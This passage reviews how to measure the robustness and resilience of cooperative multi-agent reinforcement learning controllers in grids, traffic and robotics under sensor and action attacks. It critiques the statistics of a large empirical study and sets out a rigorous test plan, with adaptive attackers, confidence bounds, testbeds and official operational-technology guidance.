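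Sun and Wang prove that a record of past behavior is not always enough to certify that a policy is safe. For example, two factories may each have a compromised robot that has behaved well so far. At worst, the robot could slow a conveyor in the first factory and jam it in the second. A plan that depends on the robot is therefore acceptable only in the first factory, but no algorithm can tell which factory it is in because the records are identical.

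They therefore split the learner's shortfall into two parts. The first is what it loses against the attack that actually happens. Their algorithm keeps this loss to the order of $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$ over $K$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the episode length, $S$ the number of states and $A$ the number of joint actions. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks as $K$ grows, even though the learner never identifies the compromised agents. The second part is the gap between the actual attack and the worst possible one, which data from the actual attack may never reveal, however much the learner collects.

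The result is theoretical and scales badly. Four agents with five actions each have 625 joint actions, and for the speed signs on Interstate 24, $\sqrt A$ would be about $10^{23}$.

### Returning to normal operation

The same limit applies when an operator wants to bring back an isolated agent. The operator could let the agent propose actions without carrying them out and have its teammates score the proposals. This trial would probably reveal a faulty sensor, but an attacker could behave well until it ended, and a backdoor would stay inactive unless its trigger appeared. It is safer to reinstall a trusted copy of the policy, replace the keys and check the sensors against independent measurements before relying on the agent again.

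If the agents keep learning after deployment, the operator must also undo what they learned from false data. The alarm comes after the attack starts, but the last step at which the CUSUM counter was zero gives an estimate of when the attack began. The natural choice is to restore parameters saved some margin before that step, since a slow attack may have begun long before the counter moved.

The physical state also takes time to recover, and policies that have rarely encountered a long traffic queue or an empty battery may handle the recovery badly. Reconnecting microgrids A and B, for instance, requires matching their voltage, frequency and phase, and then bringing back the dropped load in stages so that the restored agents don't have to handle the whole disturbance at once.

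## Measuring robustness and resilience separately

After an attack, an operator wants to know how badly the plant ran during it and how well the plant recovered. A controller can do well on one and badly on the other. Yet MARL researchers often use "robustness" and "resilience" interchangeably, a practice that Simin Li, Zihao Mao and colleagues criticize in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They define the two separately and measure both on a large scale.

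### Two formulas and one voltage trace

Let $\pi$ be the team's fixed policy, $u$ a disturbance drawn from a set $\mathcal U$, and $G_k=\sum_{t\ge k}\gamma^{t}r_t$ the discounted reward from step $k$ onwards. Robustness is the expected return while the disturbance acts:

$$J^{\text{robust}}(\pi)=\mathbb E_{u}\Big[\mathbb E\big[G_0\mid \pi,\ u,\ s_0\sim\rho_0\big]\Big],$$

where $\rho_0$ is the distribution of normal starting states. Resilience is the expected return after the disturbance has ended at time $t_u$, starting from the disturbed state $s_u$ that it left behind:

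$$J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi)=\mathbb E_{u,\,s_u}\Big[\mathbb E\big[G_{t_u}\mid \pi,\ s_{t_u}=s_u\big]\Big].$$

Here is an example with invented numbers. An attacker falsifies the readings of two voltage controllers, A and B, for five minutes and then stops. The nominal voltage is 1.00 p.u., and the true voltages are:

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
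| Attack | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Controller A | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Controller B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the reward each minute is $-|1-v|$ and rewards are not discounted, A earns −0.19 during the attack and B earns −0.36, so A is more robust. In the five minutes afterwards, A earns −0.14 and B earns −0.05, so B is more resilient. A could be a controller that responds weakly to its readings, like the proportional controller in the microgrid example.

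Both formulas measure return and not loss of return. A team whose return falls from 100 to 70 under attack is more robust by this definition than one whose return falls from 60 to 58. That is the right ranking for an operator who has to choose between them, but it doesn't show which team is more sensitive to attack. (ERNIE's lead on noisy traffic lights had the same ambiguity, because most of it was already there without noise.)

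The resilience score also depends on how far each controller fell. B starts its recovery from 0.92 and A from 0.96. In the experiments, each team also recovers from the state it reached itself. *Resiliency and Robustness of Complex, Multi-Genre Networks* (2016) notes that the recovery time of complex systems typically depends on how badly they are damaged, and that a system without robustness often fails beyond recovery. To compare recovery alone, a tester would need to start both controllers from the same disturbed states.

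Some definitions of resilience include the attack itself. *Resilience* (2026) treats robustness as one of its two dimensions, alongside adaptivity. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) includes both absorbing damage and recovering from it. If all ten minutes count, A loses 0.33 and B loses 0.41, so A becomes the more resilient controller on the same trace. Resilience scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the definitions match.

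### How the study reached 82,620 experiments

Simin Li and colleagues trained teams with MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO on 18 simulated tasks. In six tasks, two robotic hands push, swing, stack, turn or throw objects. In another six, drones fly to their goals, sometimes among obstacles or through an opposing swarm. In three others, agents control voltage on networks with 33, 141 and 322 buses, using 6, 22 and 38 agents respectively.

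The last three tasks concern traffic. One uses a synthetic five-by-five grid of traffic signals, and in the other two a line of vehicles follows a leader. The researchers left out the one task that models a real road network, with 28 junctions in Monaco, because its agents differ in what they can observe and do. The traffic results therefore come from the easier case of interchangeable agents.

There are 13 disturbances:

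| What the disturbance changes | Forms | Agents affected | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Gaussian noise, greedy gradient attack, learned attack | All, or one | 6 |
| Actions | Random, greedy worst-case, learned worst-case | All, or one | 6 |
| Environment | Altered settings, such as solar output or obstacle size | All | 1 |

The budget $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 when the disturbance affects all agents and 0.2 when it affects one. For actions, $\varepsilon$ is the weight of the hostile policy in a mixture with the agent's own. The paper is inconsistent about the learned attack on one agent's actions. In the appendix, the hostile policy acts with probability 1, which would give it full control of the agent and make the test far harsher than a weight of 0.2.

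The researchers also varied 15 hyperparameters, which are settings that a designer fixes before training, such as the learning rate. They changed one at a time from a common default, which gave 34 configurations. Each model went through 27 evaluations: one without a disturbance, 13 for robustness and 13 for resilience. With five random seeds, the total is

$$5\times27\times18\times34=82{,}620.$$

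By this count, the evidence comes from 3,060 trained models, each scored in 27 ways. The count has no separate factor for the three algorithms, so it isn't clear how the 34 configurations are divided among them. The experiments took about 230,000 GPU-hours.

### When good teamwork predicts robustness

Designers usually tune a team for its normal performance, which the study calls cooperation. Simin Li and colleagues therefore checked, for each kind of disturbance, whether the models that did best in normal conditions also did best during and after the disturbance. They usually did when the disturbance was mild, but the correlation weakened almost linearly as the damage grew ($r=0.85$ for robustness and $0.76$ for resilience).

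This result is partly arithmetic. If noise barely affects a team, its score under noise is almost the same as its normal score, so the two must correlate. The finding is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for the advice to handle small disturbances by optimising cooperation. It does show that normal performance is a poor guide to performance under a severe attack.

When actions were disturbed, the trend across the three algorithms was weak ($r=0.37$, $p=0.19$ for robustness). It became significant only after the researchers excluded MADDPG, which performed unusually well when a single agent's actions were disturbed.

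The algorithms did not differ significantly overall, but MADDPG did better when actions were disturbed, and MAPPO and HAPPO did better when observations were. MADDPG's advantage plausibly comes from the noise it adds to its actions throughout training, which means it trains with imperfect actions. The advantage of MAPPO and HAPPO has been attributed to their centralised critic, but MADDPG trains with one too, so the critic can't explain the difference.

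### Robustness to one disturbance and not another

The study's most useful warning for an operator is that good performance under one kind of disturbance is weak evidence of good performance under another. Models that did well with disturbed observations often did not do well with disturbed actions or a changed environment. Policies trained with EIR-MAPPO to withstand hostile actions had already proved vulnerable to false observations.

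Simin Li and colleagues overstate their result when they call these categories uncorrelated. Their one-way analysis of variance shows only that correlations are lower between categories than within them ($F=9.53$ for robustness and 14.51 for resilience). They report a similar but smaller difference between disturbing one agent and disturbing all of them ($F=4.36$ and 7.00). That comparison also changes the budget, which is twice as large when one agent is disturbed.

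The statistics may have a further problem. Thirteen disturbances form 78 distinct pairs, but the degrees of freedom in the first test imply 156 values, as if every pair had been counted twice. The second test implies 144 values, which is 12 times 12 and would include each disturbance's perfect correlation with itself. If this reading is right, counting each pair once would roughly halve the $F$ values. The difference between observations, actions and environment would still be significant, but the one between single agents and whole teams probably would not.

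Almost all these models learned without any disturbance, so the correlations describe robustness that a model happened to have. They don't show how far training against one attack protects against another.

Two drone tasks show robustness and resilience coming apart within one team. In the first, a gradient attack slightly shifted both drones' observations. They still reached the area of their goals but kept drifting off the exact positions, and once the attack stopped they had no such trouble. This team recovered well but wasn't robust. In the second task, the researchers added more and larger obstacles, and the drones still reached their goal with minor collisions. The recovery test then removed the disturbance and started them close to the goal. One accelerated too hard and overshot, and both struggled to settle. (The appendix gives these two cases under each other's headings.)

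The second case is an odd example of failed recovery because the drones had suffered no obvious damage. They were near their goal but had rarely started from there in training. A low resilience score can therefore mean either that a policy can't undo harm or only that the test started the agents in an unfamiliar position.

### What tuning changed

In 9 of the 18 tasks, the choice of hyperparameters affected performance more than the choice of algorithm. Three settings helped on average: a higher learning rate for the critic than for the policy, the leaky ReLU activation function, and early stopping, which here means keeping the best version saved during training instead of the last. Three common techniques hurt on average: generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which smooths the estimate of how much better an action was than expected; PopArt, which rescales the critic's targets; and parameter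 sharing, which gives all agents the same network.

These averages hide large differences between tasks. On two standard benchmarks outside the 18 tasks, the researchers found:

| Task | Default | Without GAE | Without parameter sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, three marines | 18.62 | 18.80 | 11.58 |
| HalfCheetah, six agents | 19,273 | 6,629 | 28,280 |

Sharing helped the identical marines but hurt the robot, whose joints do different jobs. It also helped in the traffic tasks when combined with other good settings, which gives some support to the shared policy on Interstate 24. But Simin Li and colleagues suggest that sharing may make a policy more vulnerable when other agents are disturbed.

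The effects of the individual recommendations also do not simply add up. In a regression on the combined settings, leaky ReLU and switching off GAE had small but statistically significant negative weights, although each had helped when changed alone.

The headline result came from choosing the best settings for each task:

| Change | Cooperation | Robustness | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best settings for each task | +52.60% | +34.78% | +60.34% |
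| The same settings, applied to ERNIE | +89.43% | +65.83% | +82.96% |
| Early stopping, in combination | +2.85% | +13.62% | +2.48% |

For individual settings, the study scales a gain by what default training had achieved over an untrained model:

$$\frac{R_{\text{new}}-R_{\text{default}}}{R_{\text{default}}-R_{\text{untrained}}}.$$

On this scale, if an untrained team scores −200 and default training raises that to −100, a 34.78% improvement brings the score to about −65. If default training had reached only −190, the same percentage would add only 3.5 points. Dividing by such a small gain may explain why changing one hyperparameter could move a task's robustness by as much as 1,123%. The researchers limited the most extreme values before averaging.

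### How much of the gain comes from selection

In this study's variant of early stopping, the software scores the model on cooperation, robustness and resilience at each evaluation during training, and keeps the version with the highest sum. The final results use the same kinds of score. Simin Li and colleagues write that this ensures the saved model is no worse than the last version. Choosing the highest sum does guarantee this on the scores used for the choice, but the saved model could still do worse on a new test.

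Suppose 20 saved versions of a team are equally good, and their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 9 points too high on average, so reporting it will make the method appear about 9 points better than it is.

Choosing the best settings for each task adds a second round of selection. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that the bias from this kind of selection grows with the number of configurations and shrinks with the number of runs per configuration. With ten or fewer seeds, tuning each environment separately inflated results several times as much as choosing one setting for all of them. The MARL study tunes each task separately, with 34 configurations and five seeds.

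The usual remedy is to choose settings on one set of runs and report results on another. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, show that settings can overfit to the seeds used for tuning, and recommend separate seeds for testing. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also favors tuning and reporting in separate stages. The MARL study reports robustness and resilience on the same five seeds used to train the models, and neither the paper nor its appendix describes a test on held-out seeds, tasks or attacks.

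The ERNIE experiment comes closest to an independent check. The researchers chose the settings on ordinary algorithms and then trained new teams with ERNIE's sensitivity penalty. The gains were larger than before, so they probably aren't all due to chance. But the tasks and disturbances were the same, and if the chosen settings included early stopping, the software also selected the ERNIE teams on the reported measures. Early stopping added only about 2.5% to resilience, so it can't account for most of the 60% resilience gain, although the choice of settings might account for some of it.

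### Averages, and attacks that have not stopped

The formula for robustness averages over disturbances, which suits random faults. An attacker chooses the disturbance, so a security test should ask for the minimum:

$$J^{\text{worst}}(\pi)=\min_{u\in\mathcal U}\ \mathbb E\big[G_0\mid \pi,\ u,\ s_0\sim\rho_0\big].$$

Suppose team 1 scores 90 under twelve disturbances and 10 under a thirteenth, while team 2 scores 80 under all thirteen. Team 1 has the higher average, 83.8 against 80, but an attacker who finds the thirteenth disturbance reduces its score to 10. The learned attacks in the study search for the worst case within their own type, but averaging their results with those for Gaussian noise and random actions makes the worst cases they find less visible.

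The environment disturbance is the exception, because Simin Li and colleagues drew 50 sets of conditions and reported the worst result. But some of the settings they varied, such as the penalty for drone collisions and the weight of the reward for turning an object, change the scoring rule rather than the physical system. A team can therefore score lower in a draw with stricter scoring even if it behaves the same way.

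The resilience formula has a different gap because it measures only what happens after the attack has ended. In a real plant, damage grows while the operator is still detecting and isolating the attack. The attacker may also stay active during the recovery, or strike again when the batteries are empty. The formula covers none of this, so a team of agents with an excellent score might never reach the point where measurement starts in a real plant.

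False data can also remain in the controller after the attack ends, as the accumulated error did in the frequency-control study by Dini and colleagues. The recovery test starts a new episode from the disturbed physical state, and the study's software clears a recurrent network's memory when it prepares an agent to act. If the software also does this in the recovery test, such an agent has to recover from the physical disturbance but not from the effects of false data on its memory.

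### Time, depth, area and limits

Control engineers describe a disturbance by the curve that performance follows, and each measure answers a different question about the curve. For the two invented controllers the answers are:

| Measure | Question it answers | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to recover to within 1% of nominal | How long until operation is normal again? | More than 5 minutes | 2 minutes |
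| Lowest point | How near did the plant come to a hard limit? | 0.96 p.u. | 0.92 p.u. |
| Area of lost performance | How much did the whole incident cost? | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Time below 0.95 p.u. | Did the plant break its safety limit, and for how long? | 0 minutes | 4 minutes |

Recovery time depends heavily on what counts as recovered. If the target is the 5% band instead of the 1% band, the ranking reverses. A's recovery time is then zero because it never left the band, while B takes one minute to recover.

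The area depends on when the measurement stops. If A stays at 0.98, it loses another 0.02 every minute while B loses nothing. After 15 minutes, A has lost 0.43 and B has still lost only 0.41. A short collapse and a long, mild loss can also have the same area, and the compromise ratio has the same weakness.

The lowest point shows how far performance fell but not how long it stayed low. Safety violations need a separate count because reward can stay normal while safety fails, as it did in the robotic-hand attacks. None of the four measures shows how much work the recovery took. To measure this, *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) proposes a recovery cost, which is the extra work an agent does to return to acceptable operation, relative to the work that remained when the disturbance struck. This distinguishes efficient recoveries from brute-force ones.

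A team's average performance can recover even when one agent's does not, so *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* tracks each agent's consumption and the inequality between agents as well as the total resource. *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (2024) measures performance over successive disruptions, compares each curve with an undisturbed reference, and combines the results into a single score. The repeated disruptions are closer to what a persistent attacker would do, but the single score doesn't show which agent or phase failed.

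How far the measures can disagree is clear from an experiment by Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*. They wanted a way to quantify the robustness that the European Union's AI Act requires of high-risk systems without specifying how to measure it. A single learned agent managed congestion on a simulated 14-bus grid, in episodes of up to 28 days with a decision every five minutes. One attacker corrupted measurements at random, one shifted them at every step by up to 10% using estimated gradients, and one learned when and how to interfere. The averages over 35 episodes were:

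| Attacker | Survival time, share of normal | Lowest reward relative to normal | Restoration time (steps) | Area per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 20% of steps | About 95% | −8.53 | 527 | 47.4 |
| Random, 40% of steps | Above 90% | −7.20 | 481 | 145.9 |
| Gradient | Above 90% | −8.54 | 467 | 9.8 |
| Learned | Below 30% | −6.47 | 518 | 109.3 |

The learned attacker is by far the most dangerous by survival time, since the grid failed in less than a third of its usual time. But it is the mildest of the four by lowest reward, and random errors at 40% of the steps are the worst by area. The rankings probably differ because a blackout ends the episode, leaving no further loss or recovery to record. Recovery measures therefore need a separate count of the cases that never recovered.

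The definition of restoration time adds to the confusion because Tjhay and colleagues count from the lowest reward to the highest one that follows, even if that is below normal. On the invented trace, restoration takes five minutes for B and seven for A, although A never gets back to 1.00. They report the highest reward reached separately, which can reveal incomplete recovery.

Tjhay and colleagues also compared the state of the attacked grid with that of an undisturbed one. After the learned attacker interfered, the state took an average of 1,057 steps, or almost four days, to reach its closest match, compared with 452 steps for the gradient attacker and between 288 and 339 for random errors. The restoration times based on reward had shown no such gap. The researchers do not specify which values should count as safe, and propose setting the thresholds with the grid's operators.

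## Designing an evaluation that can be trusted

A robustness score depends on which attacks the tester ran, so a weak controller can score well if the attacks were weak. Research on image classifiers has a long record of such mistakes. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concluded that most papers proposing a defence soon turn out to be wrong, and attributed much of this to the difficulty of testing. Teams of learned controllers are even harder to test, because the plant reacts to every false reading and two training runs can produce teams with different weaknesses.

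### A test plan in seven steps

A tester who has seen some results can easily pick limits, baselines or attacks that make a controller look good, even without meaning to. Testers should therefore fix these choices in the plan before the first run.

| Step | Common failure | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the threat model | A budget without units, timing or number of agents | Nobody could rebuild the attack from the description |
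| 2. Fix the safety limits | Judging by average reward | No count of limit violations |
| 3. Choose baselines | An untuned conventional controller | The baseline does badly even without an attack |
| 4. Choose attackers | Attacks designed for an undefended controller | No attacker trained against the defence |
| 5. Run the tests | A bug in the attack code | A larger budget does less damage |
| 6. Analyse | Treating episodes as separate training runs | Thousands of episodes but one trained team |
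| 7. Report | Averaging over all attacks | No figure for the worst attack |

A threat model should be exact enough for someone else to build the attack. Standen and colleagues describe attacks by magnitude, tempo and location. *The ART of CityLearn* (Broda-Milian, 2024), a thesis on attacks against energy management in buildings, similarly defines the attacker's budget by the share of observations changed, the entries changed and the size of each change.

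An evaluation needs to define the attacker's access just as carefully. *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (Chen, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) studied a black-box attacker who has no model of the grid but can see a learned controller's observations and query the controller with chosen inputs. In one voltage-control test, changing the demand and renewable generation readings by at most 5% pushed the grid more than three times as far outside its safe range under the learned controller as under a model-based one.

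To find the damaging direction, the attacker nudges each input up and down by a small amount $h$ and compares the results:

$$\hat g_i=\frac{L(s+he_i)-L(s-he_i)}{2h}.$$

Here $L$ is the attacker's objective, $s$ the list of inputs, and $e_i$ a vector that changes only input $i$. For a controller with 50 inputs, the attacker needs 100 queries for each gradient step. If the attacker could query only a live controller that acts every 30 seconds, one step would take 50 minutes, and the plant's state would have changed by then. An attack like this usually requires a private copy of the controller, so the threat model should specify whether the attacker has one and how many queries are allowed.

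The safety limits should be physical and should apply to the true state. For instance, a violation could be any bus voltage outside 0.95 to 1.05 p.u. for longer than a minute. A simulator can check this directly, whereas a check based on the controller's own readings would miss whatever the attacker hid. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with security agencies from several countries, also advises operators to set thresholds for switching back to a system without AI. (Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical processes.)

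The tester should run the attacks first with this fallback on, then with it off. The first run includes attackers who trigger the fallback on purpose. The second shows whether the learned policy is robust on its own or the system withstood the attacks only because of the fallback.

The evaluation must also test the version of the system that will run in the plant. Small field devices often store a network's weights with fewer digits to save memory. The US standards institute NIST warns in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) that this rounding can make a model easier to attack.

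The obvious baseline is a conventional controller that engineers have tuned with as much effort as the learned one. CISA tells operators to consider whether an established technology meets their needs before they turn to AI, and they can use this comparison to find out. In the recycling simulation by Maus and colleagues, for example, a simple rule beat every learned controller, though they caution that the rule may have suited their simulation unusually well.

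A system with no smart controller is another useful baseline. CityLearn, the building simulator that Broda-Milian used, reports buildings' costs relative to this baseline. If a learned controller's relative cost is 0.85 normally and 1.10 under attack, the buildings under attack would have been better off without it.

Attack code needs testing too. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), which re-tests an image defence, warns that attacks written for a particular defence can contain bugs. It recommends saving the finished attacks to disk and scoring them with a separate script. For a controller, a separate program could check that every saved reading stays within the budget and then replay the episode with the same weather and demand.

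Some bugs in an evaluation show up in its results. A larger attack budget should never help the defender, and a gradient attack should beat random noise of the same size. If an attacker with an unlimited budget can't make an undefended controller fail, the attack is probably broken.

### Testing with an adaptive attacker

According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), an adaptive attacker may use full knowledge of the finished defence, within the threat model. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) tested thirteen published image defences in this way. It designed each attack around reasons the defence might fail, which were found by studying the defence's paper and source code.

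For a team of learned controllers, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Freeze the whole system, including message filters, detectors and the fallback controller.
2. Train an attacker against it, with a reward for breaking the safety limits and, if the attack is meant to be stealthy, a penalty for raising alarms.
3. Repeat the training from several random seeds.
4. Add attacks trained on other controllers, since one of these did more harm than the direct attack in the four-generator microgrid.
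5. Pick the most damaging attack and measure it on new episodes.
6. If the defenders change anything, start again.

Restarts matter because the outcome of training an attacker depends partly on luck. If one training run in five finds a serious weakness in a controller, a single run will miss it 80% of the time, but ten runs will all miss it only about 11% of the time.

The new episodes remove selection bias, which also inflates the score of the best team chosen from many saved ones. If ten attacks each cause violations in 5% of episodes, and the tester runs each one for 100 episodes, the worst will typically show a rate of 8 or 9%. Reporting that rate would make the controller tested against the most attacks look worse than it is.

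An attacker may also be able to choose a different attack for each situation. *Obfuscated Gradients* therefore recommends taking the strongest attack for each image and averaging over the images. If one attack works only on sunny days and another only on cloudy ones, an attacker who checks the weather before choosing does more damage than one who always uses the same attack.

That recipe needs adapting for a plant, where the same attack can succeed on one run and fail on the next. If violations happen in 1% of episodes without any attack, ten harmless attacks, each run once on every test day, would seem to cause a violation on almost 10% of days. It is better to let the attacker choose each day's attack using information it would really have, such as the weather forecast, and then to measure the combined attack on new days.

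Some defences adapt while the system runs, for example by updating a team's beliefs about which members are hostile. Croce, Gowal and colleagues tested adaptive defences for image models in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), and none significantly improved on fixed ones. Some weakened the underlying model while needing more computation. Nobody knows whether the same holds for controllers, but a tester can check by running the same team with and without its adaptation.

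### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the controller is robust, because the attacker may have trained badly, pursued the wrong objective or run into a bug.

How much a failure should reassure an operator depends on how good the attack is at finding weaknesses. Suppose half of all controllers of some type have a serious weakness, and an attack finds it in 30% of those that do. After a failed attack, the probability that the controller has the weakness is

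$$\frac{0.5\times0.7}{0.5\times0.7+0.5}\approx0.41,$$

which is not much lower than the 0.5 the tester started with. With an attack that finds 95% of such weaknesses, the probability would drop to about 0.05.

Testers rarely know this detection rate, but they can estimate it by planting weaknesses. For instance, they could build a defended controller that relies almost entirely on one sensor and count how often the attack finds this weakness. If an attack misses a planted weakness, its failure to find others is little evidence that none exist. Even an attack that finds planted weaknesses may miss real ones, which may be subtler.

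A defence needs such a check even when there is a plausible explanation of why it should work. The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" model had very little robustness in the re-test, even though the defence drew on ideas about human vision and its gradients looked meaningful to people.

### Eighteen cells and 300 clean episodes

An evaluation could vary the attack's entry point (observations, actions or messages), its scope (one agent or all of them) and the attacker's strength (random, gradient or learned), which gives $3\times2\times3=18$ combinations. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* covers the 12 combinations for observations and actions and also tests a changed environment, but it doesn't include attacks on messages. Corrupted training and backdoors fall outside the 18 combinations and need separate tests.

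Suppose that in one cell, a learned attacker falsifies one agent's observations in 300 independent episodes and never causes a violation. If the true violation rate were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\text{upper}}=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx0.0099.$$

So the result is compatible with a violation in about one episode in 100. Dividing 3 by the number of clean episodes gives approximately this rate.

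The 5% risk of error applies to each cell separately. If the 18 cells are independent, the chance that at least one of the bounds is wrong could be as high as 60%. To be 95% confident in all of them together, the tester can replace 0.05 in the formula by $0.05/18$, which roughly doubles each bound:

| Episodes per cell, all clean | Upper bound for one cell | Upper bound that holds for all 18 cells together |
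|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 17.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.20% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% |

Whether a 1% bound is good enough depends on the system. If an episode lasts a day and the attacker is active every day, 1% allows three or four days with a violation each year. That might be tolerable for a speed sign, but a chemical plant would probably need a bound several hundred times lower.

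The episodes must also be independent. If the simulator draws its demand from only ten recorded days, 300 episodes just reuse those days. In the worst case the tester has only ten independent results, and the upper bound for the cell is then 26%.

And the bound holds only for the attacker in the test. Another attacker, even one trained by the same method from a different seed, may have found a weakness this one missed. Running more episodes can't help with that, because it only makes the estimate for the tested attacker more precise.

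### Episodes and training runs

A training seed fixes the random choices made while a policy learns, and an evaluation seed fixes the random events in a test episode. Maus and colleagues trained with a single seed and then scored each policy on ten unseen evaluation seeds. Their error bars therefore show how one trained policy's score varies with the incoming material, but not how much the scores would differ if the agents were trained again.

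That is fine for an operator who will install exactly the policy that was tested. But an operator who plans to retrain every season, or a researcher who claims that a training method is robust, needs to test many trained teams. Suppose five training runs all produce teams that pass. By the same formula, up to 45% of future runs could produce a team that fails, however many episodes each team went through. Lowering this bound to 5% would take 59 trained teams, all of which pass.

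Six of the 18 cells use a learned attacker. With ten restarts for each cell and five trained teams, the tester must train 300 attackers, before adding any transferred attacks. To save computation, the tester can screen every cell with a small number of episodes and then spend most of the effort on the cells where the damage was greatest, as long as the final figures come from new episodes.

### Choosing a testbed

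The available testbeds differ in what they simulate, and few offer everything that the plan needs.

| Testbed | Physical process | Learning agents | Attacks | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Voltage Control | Voltages on distribution networks | 6 to 38 | Random, gradient and learned, added by *Empirical Study* | Standard networks with real grid data |
| PowerGym | Voltages on distribution feeders | Usually one | None built in | Standard test feeders |
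| Grid2Op | A transmission grid | Usually one | An opponent that disconnects lines | Power-flow simulation |
| CityLearn | Energy storage and demand in buildings | One or several | Gradient and learned, added by Broda-Milian | Simulated buildings with weather data |
| SUMO and other traffic simulators | Vehicles and traffic lights | One to dozens | Random, gradient and learned, added by *Empirical Study* | Synthetic or real road layouts |
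| CAGE Challenge 4 | None, only a computer network | Five defenders | Scripted intruders | Simulated network |
| Robust Gymnasium | Varies by task | One or several | Built-in disturbances | Mostly general control tasks |
| Recycling benchmark of Maus and colleagues | Sorting and pressing waste | Two | None | No sensor noise |

All eight are software, so none tests a controller on real equipment. The hand and drone tasks in *Empirical Study* come a little closer, because they simulate real robots and the learned policies can run on those robots directly.

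Active Voltage Control is probably the best starting point for studying cooperative control of a physical process. It has up to 38 agents coupled by the power-flow equations, and the code for *Empirical Study* includes learned attackers. CAGE Challenge 4 has several agents and an intruder, but it is better suited to studying network defense than voltages or queues. The standard opponents in Grid2Op follow fixed or random rules, so a tester who wants an adaptive attacker has to train one, as Pan and colleagues did for their transmission grid.

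Combining existing tools is often easier than building a new testbed. Broda-Milian connected CityLearn to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of ready-made attacks, and used statistical tests to try to detect the attacks. Some controller designs were far more robust than others, and robust training reduced the damage further. However, the attack experiments used single agents, and the thesis discusses MARL only in an appendix that reviews earlier work.

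The recycling benchmark has two agents and a realistic industrial task but no attacks. A tester would need to add sensor noise before adding attacks. Without noise, an agent can learn to rely on tiny differences in its readings, and an attack that exploited this would look more damaging than it would be in a real plant.

### What official guidance asks of operators

Voluntary guidance from CISA and its partners recommends that operators test in stages. They start on dedicated test equipment, where they can repeat simple simulations quickly, and later move to realistic systems outside production. This later stage includes hardware-in-the-loop tests, which connect the real control device to a simulated plant so that the device's timing, rounding and communication faults become part of the test. The system should enter production for further testing only after these stages.

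Operators should also understand what makes the system fail, and compare its expected false alarms with how often real problems occur. When attacks are rare, as in the example of one in 1,000 days, most of the alarms from a detector that seems accurate can be false. CISA further advises operators to log the system's inputs and outputs, run regular red-team exercises (in which specialists play the attacker), and plan how to bypass or replace the AI when it fails.

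CISA advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before anyone notices. This advice fits fast controllers badly, because an engineer could approve a voltage setting every half hour but not 200 a second. For fast systems, people can set the permitted range in advance and step in when the system crosses a threshold. The test then has to show that the system crosses the threshold early enough for a person to respond.

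Newer guidance concerns the threat model. In May 2026 CISA launched CI Fortify, a planning initiative for operators of critical infrastructure. According to POWER's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift*, operators should assume that in a conflict, attackers will already have some access to the control network, and should prepare to run safely for weeks or months while cut off from outside networks. In October 2026 the US National Security Agency published guidance for operational technology in national security and defence settings. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* reports that this guidance also assumes intruders may already be inside.

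This suggests a test that the MARL studies lack. The tester cuts every outside connection, lets the attacker keep one device inside the network, and measures how long the agents can run the plant. The test would reveal whether the agents need a cloud service or a licence server to restart.

None of this provides a pass mark. The 2025 principles don't specify an attack budget, a number of episodes or an acceptable violation rate, and CISA notes that current AI standards mostly fit office computing better than industrial control. Work on more specific advice has begun. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a NIST concept note from April, outlines a profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure that covers operational technology and industrial control systems.

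### Unsolved problems in testing

Nobody has a good way to choose a realistic perturbation budget. Limits such as 0.1 or 5% are convenient, but an intruder who controls a data link can replace a reading entirely. A real attacker is limited by the number of devices within reach and the size of change that would set off an alarm, and both differ from plant to plant. Until budgets are based on measurements of both, an operator whose controller passes at 5% can't tell how hard the test was.

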